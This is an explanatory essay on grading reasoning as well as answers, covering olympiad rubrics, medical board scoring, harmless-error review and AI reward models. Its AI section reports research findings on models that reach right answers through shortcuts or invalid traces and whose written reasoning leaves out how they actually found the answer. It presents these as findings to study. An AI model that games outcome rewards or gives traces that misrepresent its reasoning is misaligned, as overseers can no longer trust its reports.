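# Grading reasoning as well as answers: mathematics competitions, medical boards, appeal courts and AI

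## What it means to grade reasoning as well as answers

Outcome grading scores only whether the final answer, diagnosis or verdict is right, while process grading scores the steps or reasons that led to it. The two mostly agree, because people who reason well tend to get things right, and outcome grading usually takes far less effort. They disagree when someone reaches a right answer by a bad argument, and the grader then has to decide how much the right answer should count.

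Mathematics competitions, medical boards (the bodies that certify doctors in a specialty) and appeal courts all have rules for judging reasoning as well as answers. Competition graders use a marking scheme, or rubric, which lists what earns or loses credit. Medical examiners may list critical actions, which are steps a candidate must take to get an acceptable rating on the related scale. Appeal judges ask whether a legal error at trial was harmless, meaning that it did not affect the result enough to require reversal. AI developers now face the same problem with the proofs, diagnoses and code that their models write, and they often use other models to do the grading.

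### Four combinations

A result can be right or wrong, and the reasoning behind it can be sound or flawed. The trial examples below assume that a judge decides the case without a jury and gives reasons.

| | Proof | Diagnosis | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right result, sound reasoning | A student writes two odd numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, adds them to get 2(a + b + 1), and concludes that the sum is even. | A doctor suspects a heart attack, orders an electrocardiogram and reads it correctly. | The judge convicts a guilty defendant on clear camera footage. |
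| Right result, defective reasoning | A student checks 3 + 5 and 7 + 9 and concludes that two odd numbers always have an even sum. | A doctor calls a sudden, violent headache migraine without testing for a bleed, and it happens to be migraine. | The judge convicts a guilty defendant for looking nervous. |
| Wrong result, sound reasoning | A student argues correctly to the end and miscopies the answer. | A patient has a heart attack with no chest pain or other symptoms, and a careful doctor misses it. | The judge convicts an innocent defendant on the word of several credible witnesses who are honestly mistaken. |
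| Wrong result, defective reasoning | A student divides by zero and concludes that 1 = 2. | A laboratory mixes up two samples, and a healthy patient receives a diagnosis of cancer. | The judge convicts an innocent defendant on a rumour. |

The silent heart attack and the swapped samples are examples from the US National Academies, which distinguish between misdiagnoses caused by an error in the process and those with no identifiable error. In mathematics, sound reasoning almost never produces a wrong result, because valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. The only exceptions are slips of the pen. In medicine and law, sound reasoning often produces wrong results because tests miss things and honest witnesses misremember, so a bad outcome does not by itself show that the doctor or judge did bad work.

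The hardest case to grade is a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error. Kempe's claim was true, but nobody had a correct proof of it before 1976. Outcome grading would have given Kempe full marks, while strict process grading would have given him none. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes the strict approach as normal mathematical practice, in which mathematicians reject a result that comes from faulty reasoning even if it is numerically correct. Yet zero seems too harsh as well, because Heawood used Kempe's argument to prove that five colours suffice.

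Sorting work into these rows also assumes that a grader can judge the reasoning without being swayed by the result. But AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, warns that any finding of diagnostic error is open to hindsight and outcome bias. A reviewer who knows that the patient died may see carelessness in a workup they would otherwise have considered reasonable.

### Why a right result may not repeat

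Philosophers have long asked why bad reasoning matters if the answer is right. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well as knowledge does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives a modern version from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. By the same logic, a right answer deserves full marks however it was reached.

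Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a reliable method makes future success more likely. They imagine a driver who must choose correctly at two forks on the way to Larissa, guided only by a navigation system. A reliable system and an unreliable one may both give the right direction at the first fork, but the reliable one is more likely to give the right direction at the second.

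Goldman and Olsson's argument depends on four conditions: the same kind of problem comes up again, the method is still available, the person uses it again, and a method that is reliable in one situation is reliable in similar ones. They accept that these conditions normally hold, but not always. A grader can use them to judge when grading the process is worth the effort. A doctor leaving a board exam meets all four, because the doctor will treat more patients and bring the same habits to them. A jury fails the first, because it disbands after its verdict. An appeal court therefore needs some other reason to care how a verdict was reached, such as fairness to the person convicted or the example set for judges and prosecutors, who will handle more cases.

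### How much a right answer proves

Graders who see only the answer can still infer something about the reasoning. How much they can infer depends on how easily bad reasoning would have produced the same answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(sound | right) = P(sound) × P(right | sound) ÷ P(right)

In an invented exam with 1,000 candidates, 600 reason soundly, and 95% of those get the right answer. That gives 570 right answers based on sound reasoning. The other 400 candidates reason badly, and how many of them are right depends on the type of question.

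- If the question calls for a two-way verdict, such as guilty or not guilty, bad reasoners are right 50% of the time. They add 200 right answers, and the chance that a right answer came from sound reasoning is 570 ÷ 770, or 74%.
- If the question calls for an open numerical answer, suppose that bad reasoners are right 2% of the time. They add only 8 right answers, and the chance rises to 570 ÷ 578, or 98.6%.

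A right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when there are fewer possible answers. Grading only the answer is therefore reasonable for open numerical questions but works poorly for verdicts. In both cases, though, 30 sound reasoners get the answer wrong, and a grader who looks only at answers will fail all of them.

If the share of sound reasoners rises from 60% to 95%, even a correct verdict between two options implies sound reasoning with a probability of 97%. This may be why real exam results can look better than the first calculation suggests. In *Guessing right*, Braun, Borrmann and colleagues (2019) gave virtual patients to 148 German medical students and asked them to justify each diagnosis. In every case, about three diagnoses were still possible after the medical history, so a guesser would have been right roughly a third of the time. Of 1,135 correct diagnoses, 92% came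 with a correct explanation, 7% came with an incorrect one, and 1% were guesses.

Those figures probably overstate somewhat how well the students reasoned. Braun and colleagues counted an answer as a guess only if the student admitted guessing, and they accepted any explanation that contained no false statement. Explanations were also weaker than average in a case of heart failure, where only 70% were correct. An examiner who relied on the diagnosis alone would have judged the students' reasoning fairly well overall but badly in that case.

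### What the three institutions are for

A mathematics competition ranks its contestants, so it needs scores that separate them and don't depend on who does the marking. A medical board protects future patients, so it should worry about the candidate who gets the exam case right by luck. An appeal court must decide whether to disturb an existing judgment. Reversal may mean a new trial, with older memories and perhaps missing witnesses, and the court has to weigh that against the wrong of letting a flawed conviction stand. A right result reached by defective reasoning could sensibly earn part marks in the competition, a fail from the medical board and no action from the appeal court.

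The comparison with courts has a serious weakness because juries usually give no reasons, so appeal judges have no reasoning to read. The record shows how the trial went, including errors such as admitting evidence the judge should have kept out or misstating the law to the jury. Harmless-error review therefore examines defective procedure more often than defective reasoning. Appeal judges also have no independent way to look up whether the defendant did it, whereas competition graders have a solution and medical examiners chose the patient's disease. The only answer the judges have is the jury's verdict, and an answer with just two possible values is the weakest kind of evidence about the reasoning behind it.

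### AI models as candidates and as graders

Many AI models write out a long text before they answer, called a reasoning trace, which resembles a student's working. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that prominent published training recipes mainly reward the final answer and ignore whether the trace is a valid derivation of it.

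The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for the two kinds of reward. An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward is the sum of separate scores for each step. Outcome rewards take little work to produce where a checker exists, but they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards do show this, but they take more work, and a model can more easily exploit them if the developers specify them badly.

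An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, compares or criticises other work, often the work of another model. When developers use its scores to train another model, it is called a reward model, and its mistakes affect what that model learns as well as how models are ranked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained an evaluator to find faults in proofs and added a second check on whether the reported faults were real.

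AI evaluators can test the Bayes example directly, because many of them give two-way verdicts. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied evaluators that read two responses, criticise them and choose the better one. Even with strong models of the time, between 20% and 30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique. On mathematics problems, which have many possible answers, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The arithmetic predicts this pattern, but the size of the gap is open to doubt because Wang and colleagues judged critiques by their similarity to a human's, so a good point that the human had missed could count as a flaw.

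On hard problems, AI models can give the right answer without a correct solution. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had human evaluators read AI solutions to olympiad problems. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, gave the right final answer to 30.8% of the problems that had one, but only 12.5% of those right answers came with a fully correct solution. Models have improved greatly since, but the gap between right answers and sound reasoning has not closed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested eleven newer and older models on hard science and mathematics questions. They found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of each model's correct answers came from a shortcut such as numerical search or a guessed formula. The highest figure belongs to GPT-4.1, which they chose as a weak reference.

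So an open question does not guarantee a success rate as low as the 2% in the invented example. A model that can try thousands of candidate answers and check each one will find many right answers without deriving any. Ren and colleagues flagged the fewest shortcuts on a physics benchmark, and suggest that its answers, which are formulas, may be harder to search for than whole numbers. Their percentages are rough because the panel of AI evaluators that flagged the shortcuts agreed with human experts only 75% of the time and missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed.

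One example from Ren and colleagues also shows that "defective" reasoning can be hard to define. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until one set gave the right product. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it replaced the number theory that the problem called for. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a set of primes with the right product must be the correct answer. The reasoning was valid even though it did not use the intended skill, so a rubric has to specify whether it rewards valid reasoning or use of that skill.

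Puduppully and colleagues avoided such disputes by using artificial school-level word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models only on valid reasoning traces. On the longest problems within the range of lengths seen in training, 0.5% of correct answers had an invalid trace. On the hardest and longest test problems, 31.6% did, and more than half of those invalid traces contained no error of form or arithmetic. Only comparing the trace with the problem revealed the mistake, which was typically a step that used the wrong quantity. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from models this small to frontier systems.

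Other evidence suggests that some models' correct answers usually come with sound reasoning. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model was rewarded only for final answers, yet 94.6% of the steps in its correct solutions were logically valid. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models can follow a stated set of logical rules, and found no contradictory derivations among the correct answers from three frontier models that could be checked. Weaker models did much worse. On one type of question, only 1 of a Qwen model's 23 correct answers had the required reasoning behind it. As with the medical students, a right answer is better evidence of sound reasoning when it comes from a group that mostly reasons well.

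Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces with roughly the first tenth of their sentences scrambled into nonsense. It answered about as accurately as the model trained on clean traces, but none of its traces passed the checker. The model's computation evidently included something useful that the written steps did not show. Even a perfect check of a trace therefore grades only the text, and a low mark may be a poor guide to how the model found its answer.

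## How mathematics competitions give marks for an incomplete or faulty proof

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics competition for school students, contestants write proofs for six problems over two days. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), each contestant receives a whole number of points out of seven for each problem. A jury of national team leaders approves the marking schemes before the contest, and afterwards the leaders meet the host country's markers to agree the scores.

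### The seven-point scale

Evan Chen's *Contest Rules FAQs* lists what each score traditionally means at the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Chen has marked at the IMO and runs his own contest, the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), but the list is a personal account with no official standing.

| Score | What the contestant has written |
|---|---|
| 7 | A full solution |
| 6 | A solution with a tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
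| 5 | A solution with a small gap or mistake that is not central |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant progress that goes beyond the trivial |
| 0 | Busy work, special cases, or many pages that lead nowhere |

A marker first decides whether the script contains all the main ideas of a solution. If it does, the script is a "7−", and the marker starts at seven and takes points off for slips and gaps. If at least one main idea is missing, the script is a "0+", and the marker starts at zero and adds points for progress. Scores of 3 and 4 fall between these groups, so they are rare. Markers use them mainly for problems with two separate parts and for unusual scripts in which the contestant has written nearly everything needed but not finished.

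Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains* (a problem captain is in charge of marking one problem), explains why markers rarely give scores in the middle of the scale. This makes a contestant's total about seven times the number of problems solved, plus or minus some "pocket change". A lead of more than a few points then comes from solving more problems and depends little on the details of the marking schemes.

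The British olympiad marks problems out of ten. According to the UK Mathematics Trust's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2025 Markers’ report* (2025), a script without a complete argument can earn up to 4 marks, and on many problems no script can score exactly 5. Other contests do award marks in the middle of the scale. An international olympiad that marks out of seven gives 4 to 6 points to a contestant who has generally solved the problem but with substantial shortcomings, according to Formula of Unity's *Solutions for grade R5* (2026).

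The UK team's results at the 2026 IMO, published by the British Mathematical Olympiad (2026), fit Chen's description well. Of the team's 36 scores, 34 were 7, 1 or 0, and the other two were a 6 and a 3. But points for unsolved problems still decided two medals. Four of the six contestants solved the same three problems, though one of the four lost a point. Three of them finished on 22 and won bronze. The other earned a 3 and two 1s on unsolved problems, finishing on 26 and winning silver, for which the boundary was 23. A fifth contestant solved four problems, worth 28, and reached the gold boundary of 29 with a single point for an unfinished attempt.

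### What an error costs

The cost of an error depends mainly on whether it touches the central difficulty of the problem. Whether it changed the answer matters much less. Problem 2 of the British first round in 2025 asked for all real numbers x, y and z satisfying

x² + 2yz = 4, y² + 2zx = 4, z² + 2xy = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (x − y)(x + y − 2z) = 0, so either x = y or x + y = 2z. Many candidates divided both sides by x − y and kept only x + y = 2z. This division is valid only when x and y differ, so they had dropped the case x = y without noticing. That case leads to (z − x)² = −3, which is impossible for real numbers, so the candidates still found all four solutions. They got low scores because the markers considered showing that x = y gives no solutions a vital part of the problem, though an appeal court might have called the error harmless.

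In Problem 3, candidates had to count the ways of reassembling a square grid from one small square and ten L-shaped pieces of different sizes. The usual method works only if the pieces always nest inside one another in order of size. They do, but many candidates assumed this instead of proving it. The UK Mathematics Trust reports that a large number of scripts with the correct answer, 2025, got less than half marks for this reason. That answer was also easy to guess because it was the year of the contest. Markers were lenient with candidates who counted eleven L-shaped pieces instead of ten, although this slip would normally produce a wrong total. A candidate who made this slip in an otherwise sound proof could therefore score well above one who reached 2025 without proving that the pieces nest.

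Marking schemes also separate a claim that is true but unproved from one that is false. The International Mathematics Competition for university students (IMC, 2026) set a problem about the area that a family of line segments covers. The main step, worth 4 of the 10 points, was to prove that this region always contains a certain trapezium or hourglass shape. A flawed proof of this earned 3 of the 4 points, and stating it without proof earned 2. Claiming that the region was exactly that shape earned none, because the region can be larger. A rule that caps or cancels a score whatever else the contestant did well is called a gate. This one cancelled only the points for the main step.

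### What a right answer earns without a proof

When a problem asks for a proof, a bare answer usually earns nothing. *BMO Marking*, the British Mathematical Olympiad's notes for candidates, gives the example of a 2002–3 problem with four missing digits in the value of 34! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 34). A candidate who wrote the correct digits without reasons received no marks. The examiners were marking the explanation. They had little reason to suspect a lucky guess, since there are 10,000 ways to fill in four digits.

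One 2021 USEMO problem is to find every whole number n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors. The correct list alone earns 0 points, though it would rank above a proof with a wrong answer if only answers were graded. A complete proof that ends with an incorrect list earns 6, because markers deduct one point for the mistake.

On some problems, a correct answer does earn marks. On a counting problem in 2026, the IMC (2026) gave 1 of the 10 points for the correct final formula, but nothing for only checking particular values. Another problem asked whether there is a differentiable function f for which f′(f(x)) = |x| for every x. Contestants who wrote down a correct function got 4 of the 5 points, even if they had guessed it, and the last point was for checking that it worked. Giving most of the points for the function makes sense because a single example settles the question, and anyone can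 check it by substitution. A blind guess is also unlikely to succeed. The official IMC (2026) solution is k|x|ᵃ, where a is (1 + √5)/2 and k is a constant that depends on a.

Organisers can write problems to be graded on the answer alone. Under the *Round 2 Grading Criteria* of the USAMTS, an American contest, one puzzle earned all 5 points for placing a set of numbers correctly. Entrants lost one point for each misplaced number and did not have to justify their answers. The UK Mathematics Trust's *Mathematical Olympiad for Girls 2025 Markers’ report* (2025) includes an opening question that required only answers.

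### Additive and non-additive rubrics

An additive rubric gives points for separate items and adds them up. One algebra problem at the 2026 IMC had five steps worth 2 points each, so a contestant who completed three of them scored 6 out of 10. Olympiad markers often avoid additive rubrics because incomplete work can earn nearly as many points as a full solution.

Chen's best-known example is a problem with two halves, for which markers use the shorthand "2 + 2 = 7". Either half alone earns 2 points and both together earn 7, so finishing the problem earns an extra 3 points. Chen has also seen 1 + 1 = 7, where the extra is 5 points, and 3 + 5 = 7, where it is −1 because the halves add up to 8.

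For small observations, often only the best one counts. If a contestant makes three observations worth 1 mark each and another worth 2, the score is 2 rather than 5. The IMC used such a rule in 2026 for a problem that asked contestants to show that, for any finite set of points in the plane, some chessboard pattern puts all the points in white squares. A proof for points whose coordinates are all fractions earned 2 marks, and so did a proof for coordinates with no fractional relation among them. A contestant with both proofs still got 2, because they left most sets of points in between uncovered.

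The marks for a step can also depend on what else the contestant has proved. A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for the first whole number (the base case) and that each case implies the next. An otherwise complete proof that omits an easy base case might lose 1 point. But a contestant who proves only the base case may earn no points, because that step may be trivial and bring them no closer to a solution.

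Even a rubric described as additive may give extra points for a complete proof. For a hard geometry problem in 2020, the USEMO listed four "totally additive" items worth 1, 1, 2 and 0 points. These add up to 4, but a contestant with all four had a perfect solution and received 7. The 0-point item therefore added 3 points for a contestant who already had the other three.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a contest has six problems, each with two halves. One contestant solves half of every problem, while another fully solves three and writes nothing on the rest. In the additive version, the halves of each problem are worth 3 and 4 points, and the first contestant solves three 3-point halves and three 4-point halves.

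| Points for the two halves | Six half-solutions | Three full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (additive) | 21 | 21 |
| 2 and 2 | 12 | 21 |
| 1 and 1 | 6 | 21 |

At the 2026 IMO, 21 points earned a bronze medal and 12 earned no medal. The half-solver with 12 would not receive an honourable mention either, because that requires a score of seven on at least one problem, but someone who solved one problem and left five blank would. In the additive version, a half-solver who happened to find the 4-point half of every problem would score 24 and beat the contestant with three solutions.

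The UK Mathematics Trust's *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1* (2025) tells candidates on its front page that one complete solution gains more credit than several unfinished attempts. This ranking is the organisers' preference, not a mathematical fact, since someone who gets halfway through six hard problems may have more ideas than someone who finishes three.

Chen prefers strict rubrics partly because different people write the marking scheme for each problem. Suppose Alice solves Problems 1 and 2 and scores 14. Bob solves Problems 1 and 3, and also gets 5 points on Problem 2 because its captain is generous. Bob finishes with 19, although both solved two problems. Chen would usually limit an incomplete solution to 2 points, so that a generous captain has little effect on the scores.

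The limit does not always ensure that a contestant who solves more problems scores higher. If c is the most that an unsolved problem can earn, a contestant who solves k of the six problems can score up to 7k + c(6 − k). A rival with one more solution and no partial marks scores 7(k + 1), which is lower whenever c(6 − k) is more than 7. This never happens if c is 1. If c is 2, it can happen when k is 2 or less, since two solutions and four scores of 2 make 22, against 21 for three solutions. If c is 4, it can happen even when k is 4, since four solutions and two scores of 4 make 36, against 35 for five solutions. In practice few people would earn the maximum on every problem they failed to solve, so a limit of 2 makes such reversals unlikely.

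### Rubrics that contestants can exploit

A more serious objection to generous schemes is what they teach contestants to do. In the blog post *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), Chen calls a rubric exploitable if knowing it would encourage a contestant to do anything other than solve as many problems as possible. Contests happen every year with similar schemes, and contestants and their coaches learn from past ones, so markers have to do more than put the scripts in the right order.

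Chen gives several examples of what contestants might learn to do. A beginner who doubts that they can solve anything might test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, hoping that special cases earn a point. An experienced contestant might give up on the day's hardest problem and look for easy observations instead. Anyone who knows that "find all" problems have two halves can go straight for the easier one. Contestants would also have to decide how long to spend writing down every minor fact they notice.

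A contestant can often turn a geometry problem into a long calculation with coordinates. By tradition, IMO markers give no points for such a calculation if it is incomplete. In Chen's example, Alice sees that the calculation is too messy to finish and abandons it, while Bob fills five pages before giving up. If Bob earned partial credit, coaches would have to train students to start calculations they did not expect to finish.

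Publishing a scheme makes any weakness in it more useful to contestants. Chen once thought that the IMO should obviously publish its schemes, but now has doubts. At the 2018 IMO, contestants could earn a point on Problem 2 by proving that no term of a sequence could be zero. Chen's first thought as a coach, on seeing such an item, is to tell every student to look for similar ones. Yet Chen publishes the USEMO's schemes in full, believing that knowing them would not change how anyone approaches the contest. By this argument, organisers should fix an exploitable scheme, because keeping it secret leaves the weakness in place.

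Chen offers no data on how often contestants behave this way. The claim that IMO schemes have become more additive is also a personal observation, and the UK results give it little support, since an additive scheme should produce more scores between 2 and 5. In line with Chen's worry, however, four of the five UK contestants who failed to solve Problem 6 got exactly 1 point for it, and for one of them that point made the difference between silver and gold. The point may have been for an easy observation or a hard one, and the scores alone don't show which.

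The 2026 IMC marking schemes are public, and a coach might exploit at least one item in them. On the problem about line segments, a contestant with no other points could earn 1 point for an "inspiring picture". An hourglass with correctly labelled corners qualified, and so did an unlabelled hourglass and trapezium on the same page. A contestant would still have to know which shapes to draw, but a coach could reasonably advise everyone to sketch whatever they can.

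Scheme writers can limit the damage without abolishing partial credit. Chen advises captains to give a point for applying a theorem to the right object and drawing a conclusion from it, but nothing for merely naming the theorem. The IMC likewise gave nothing on its chessboard problem for naming Dirichlet's or Kronecker's theorem without stating and applying it correctly. One problem in the British notes involved triangles in which two sides, BX and CX, are equal. Candidates earned 0 marks for restating this as the equality of two angles in the same triangle, because that is a standard fact. They earned 1 for linking it to an angle elsewhere in the figure and 2 for linking it to a pair of parallel lines.

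The usual argument for generous marking is that low scores discourage students. The 1,756 entrants in the 2025 British first round averaged 12.6 marks out of 60, and half scored 11 or less, about the value of one problem. Chen accepts the concern and reluctantly allows some easy points on the first problem of each day at the IMO. But Chen would prefer to set four problems a day instead of three, with two of them easy, so that weaker contestants have twice as many chances to solve one.

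Partial credit also allows a finer ranking. If each of the six problems were worth either 0 or 7, there would be only seven possible totals, and four members of the UK team would have tied on 21. Whole-number marks from 0 to 7 allow 43 totals. But the extra detail is useful only if partial marks measure ability. When they depend on which captain was generous, they separate contestants more or less at random, and this can decide a medal. Strict limits on partial credit reduce that risk and still break many ties, so they seem the better choice for a contest that exists to rank people. Additive marking is better suited to an exam meant to show which techniques a student has learned.

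### Follow-through credit in school exams

School exams also give marks for later work that rests on an earlier mistake. Examiners in England call this follow-through credit "error carried forward". Under the *GCSE Physics 8463/1F Paper 1 Foundation Tier Mark scheme* (2023) from AQA, one of England's main exam boards, a student who gets a wrong value in one step of a calculation does not lose all the marks that follow. Under AQA's *Mark scheme* (2021) for the same paper, examiners should penalise any error in a structured question only once.

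In one question from 2023, students had to find the specific heat capacity (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree) of an iron block. They read the temperature rise from a graph and divided 26,000 joules by the product of the mass, 2.0 kg, and the rise. The correct rise is 26 °C, which gives 500. A student who misread the rise as 28 °C would get about 464. The final answer is wrong, but the student loses only the mark for the temperature and gets 3 out of 4.

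Follow-through credit works in a calculation because dividing by 28 takes the same skill as dividing by 26. In a proof, however, a false step can leave the later steps unsupported, so competition markers tend to give this credit only for the parts of a problem that resemble a calculation. In the British problem about 34!, a candidate who got one digit wrong could still earn all 6 marks for the last two digits if the method failed only because of the earlier mistake. USAMTS markers also gave a point for using the volume formula correctly on a pyramid whose top the student had put in the wrong place.

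Follow-through credit becomes unfair when a mistake lets the student skip some of the later work. At the 2026 IMC, contestants had to show that cos(cos x) = sin(sin x) has no real solutions. Sine repeats every 2π, so the proof must include a term 2πk, where k is any whole number, and show that k can only be 0. A contestant who forgot this term lost 1 point for the omission and another 2 for not showing that k must be 0, a step the mistake had let them skip. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), for a mathematics qualification, contains a similar idea. A student who miscopies a number can keep all the method marks, and in the worked example the examiner notes that the slip has not made the question easier. Scotland's exam board, the SQA, is stricter. In an example from its *Physics* marking principles, a student who puts 1.55 into a formula instead of 1.5 loses the marks for that step and for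 the final answer, and keeps 1 of 3.

School examiners are much more generous than olympiad markers to an answer without working. AQA's *Mark scheme* (2025) for GCSE physics gives full marks for a correct number on its own, but not for one reached by incorrect working. New York State's education department (NYSED) warns its physics examiners that two errors sometimes cancel out and leave a correct answer, and tells them to read all of the working. A student who shows a faulty method can therefore score lower than one who uses the same method but shows no working.

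## How medical board exams score the path to a diagnosis

A doctor who names the right disease can still harm the patient by starting treatment too late or ordering a dangerous test. Medical boards therefore give credit for what a candidate does before and after the diagnosis, and some limit the score of anyone who leaves out a vital step. The American Board of Emergency Medicine (ABEM) did both in its oral exam, which it retired after 2025.

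### Critical actions in the old emergency medicine exam

In its last years the exam took place by video call, with seven cases of up to 15 minutes each, according to ABEM's *Take & Pass the Exam*. In five of them the examiner presented one simulated patient, supplied the findings and spoke for the nurses and consultants. The examiner then rated the candidate on eight scales from 1 to 8, with 5 as the lowest acceptable rating. No scale was for the diagnosis alone. One was for the patient's outcome, and another was for "comprehension of pathophysiology", meaning how well the candidate understood the disease process behind the symptoms.

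ABEM also chose critical actions for its cases and linked each one to a scale. The examiner had to give at least 5 on that scale if the candidate took the action, and 4 or lower if not. ABEM picked the actions that best separated acceptable from unacceptable performance, so they did not cover everything a good doctor would do.

Take an invented case in which a man arrives with fever, confusion and a stiff neck. The candidate suspects bacterial meningitis, orders a test of the spinal fluid and names the disease correctly when the result comes back. But the candidate gives no antibiotics until then, and such a delay can kill. If prompt antibiotics were a critical action on the patient management scale, the ratings might look like this:

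| Scale | Antibiotics at once | Antibiotics after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 7 | 7 |
| Problem solving | 6 | 6 |
| Patient management | 7 | 4 |
| Resource utilization | 6 | 6 |
| Health care provided (outcome) | 7 | 4 |
| Interpersonal relations and communication | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension of pathophysiology | 6 | 6 |
| Clinical competence (overall) | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 6.6 | 5.6 |

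Only the 4 for patient management is compulsory. The lower ratings for outcome and overall competence are the examiner's own judgment, and without them the average would be 6.25. The passing score for the whole exam was 5.25, according to ABEM's *2025 Winter Oral Certification Examination Scoring* (2025). If all ratings count equally, this candidate is still above that level after a potentially fatal delay. Missing a critical action therefore limited one rating but did not automatically fail the case. At most it could turn an 8 into a 4, lowering the case average by half a point.

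The rule could also help a candidate. One who gave antibiotics at once as a precaution, while wrongly believing the illness was viral, would get at least 5 for patient management. The rule is less clear when a scale has two critical actions and the candidate takes only one. ABEM's description of a 3 or 4 includes missing "one or more" critical actions, which suggests the lower rating applies.

Reasoning counted mainly through the pathophysiology scale. ABEM's *Detailed Performance Criteria* (2024) instructs examiners to give a relatively low rating to someone who carries out a routine procedure without understanding why it works. On the overall scale, examiners could discount minor factual errors even if these affected the patient's outcome. A candidate who misremembered a dose might lose marks for outcome but keep a good rating for competence. This is sensible because the board wants to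 know how the doctor will handle future patients.

The other two cases were structured interviews, which ABEM added in 2020 to learn more about how candidates make decisions (Gottlieb, Holzman and colleagues, 2026, *Validity Evidence for the New American Board of Emergency Medicine Certifying Examination*). In an example from ABEM's *Types of Cases and Samples*, a candidate who ordered an abdominal scan might have to say what they would look for on it. The examiner awarded 25 points across eight stages, from taking the history to handing over the patient's care. The final diagnosis was one stage, so it would be worth about 3 points if the points were spread evenly, but some cases put more weight on particular stages.

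About 95% of candidates passed the oral exam in recent sittings. They had already passed a written exam, so most probably reasoned well, and the extra scales were most useful for finding the few who had learned the routines without understanding them.

### The exam that replaced it

More than 300 emergency physicians took the first sitting of the new certifying exam in Raleigh, North Carolina, between 9 and 12 March 2026, according to ABEM's *American Board of Emergency Medicine Launches Inaugural Certifying Exam* (2026). The exam has ten cases. In six, candidates perform a task, such as scanning a volunteer with ultrasound or breaking bad news to an actor. Two test how candidates prioritise several patients at once, and two test clinical decision-making through a 15-minute discussion.

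In the sample discussion from ABEM's *Case Materials Clinical Decision-Making* (2024), a 14-year-old girl has collapsed without warning while running a 400-metre race. She now feels well, and her physical examination, blood tests and heart ultrasound are normal. The candidate has to say what they would ask her and what they would examine, list the possible diagnoses, interpret her tests, including an electrocardiogram, and decide on her care. Fainting during exercise can be a sign of a dangerous heart condition, although most faints in teenagers are harmless. A candidate who orders the electrocardiogram out of habit makes the right decision but must still be able to explain it.

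ABEM's *Certifying Exam Scoring* lists nine general criteria for these discussions. Two directly concern understanding, requiring candidates to discuss the rationales for their clinical decisions and show that they understand the pathophysiology. Naming the correct final diagnosis is not one of the nine, although a candidate on the wrong track will struggle to choose the right tests and treatment. The list gives no weights, so it doesn't show how much a good rationale counts toward the score.

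It also does not mention critical actions. The Council of Residency Directors in Emergency Medicine (CORD), whose members train the candidates, advises putting one to three automatic failure criteria in each practice case. But its *Recommendations for Creation of Practice ABEM Certifying Exam Cases* (2026) also acknowledges that information on how to create ABEM's case types is limited, so the advice is weak evidence that the real exam has such criteria.

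The new exam relies more on the examiner's judgment. Gorgas and Ankel (2025), two ABEM officers, write in *More human, less machine* that the old scoring was highly structured, while the new scoring balances standard criteria with "holistic and subjective" ratings. Each case can include an overall rating of the candidate's performance, which they say makes the scores more reliable. They accept that subjective ratings can introduce bias, and ABEM will have several people score the cases most at risk of it.

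ABEM tried out the exam in June 2025 with 30 certified emergency physicians, some acting as candidates and others as examiners. Gottlieb and colleagues asked the examiners how clear the scoring instructions were. Of ten responses about the decision-making cases, six were "mostly", three were "somewhat", one was "not at all" and none was "completely". Five of the twelve responses about the prioritisation cases were also in the bottom two categories. Nine of the ten responses about decision-making agreed that the examiner understood how to run the case, so the difficulty was in turning what the candidate said into a score.

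The scoring of rationales does not fully explain this, because no examiner called the instructions for the procedure or ultrasound cases completely clear either, though only two responses were available for each. ABEM had nine months to improve the instructions before the first real sitting. The pilot did not test whether examiners scored the cases as intended. Gottlieb and colleagues, who all work for ABEM, sit on its board or advise it as consultants, leave that to later research. The old exam's reliability was above 0.95, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores, and the new exam still has to match it.

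### The "unsafe" mark

For the European Diploma in Radiology, candidates study medical images and work through ten reasoning cases, each worth up to 10 points. Under the rules in *The European Diploma in Radiology (EDiR)* (2018), an examiner could mark any case "unsafe" for a catastrophic error that would have a major impact on the patient. The error could be in what the candidate saw, how they interpreted it or what they proposed to do. An unsafe case scored 0, however good the rest of the answer was.

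The current rules, in the European Board of Radiology's *All about the examination*, keep the mark but attach it to "mandatory" cases, and not every sitting has one. A candidate with two unsafe cases fails. A candidate with one can pass only by meeting several further conditions:

- No other case may have a score of 1.5 or less.
- The candidate may have failed at most one other case.
- The score for the reasoning part must be at least the pass mark plus 5%.

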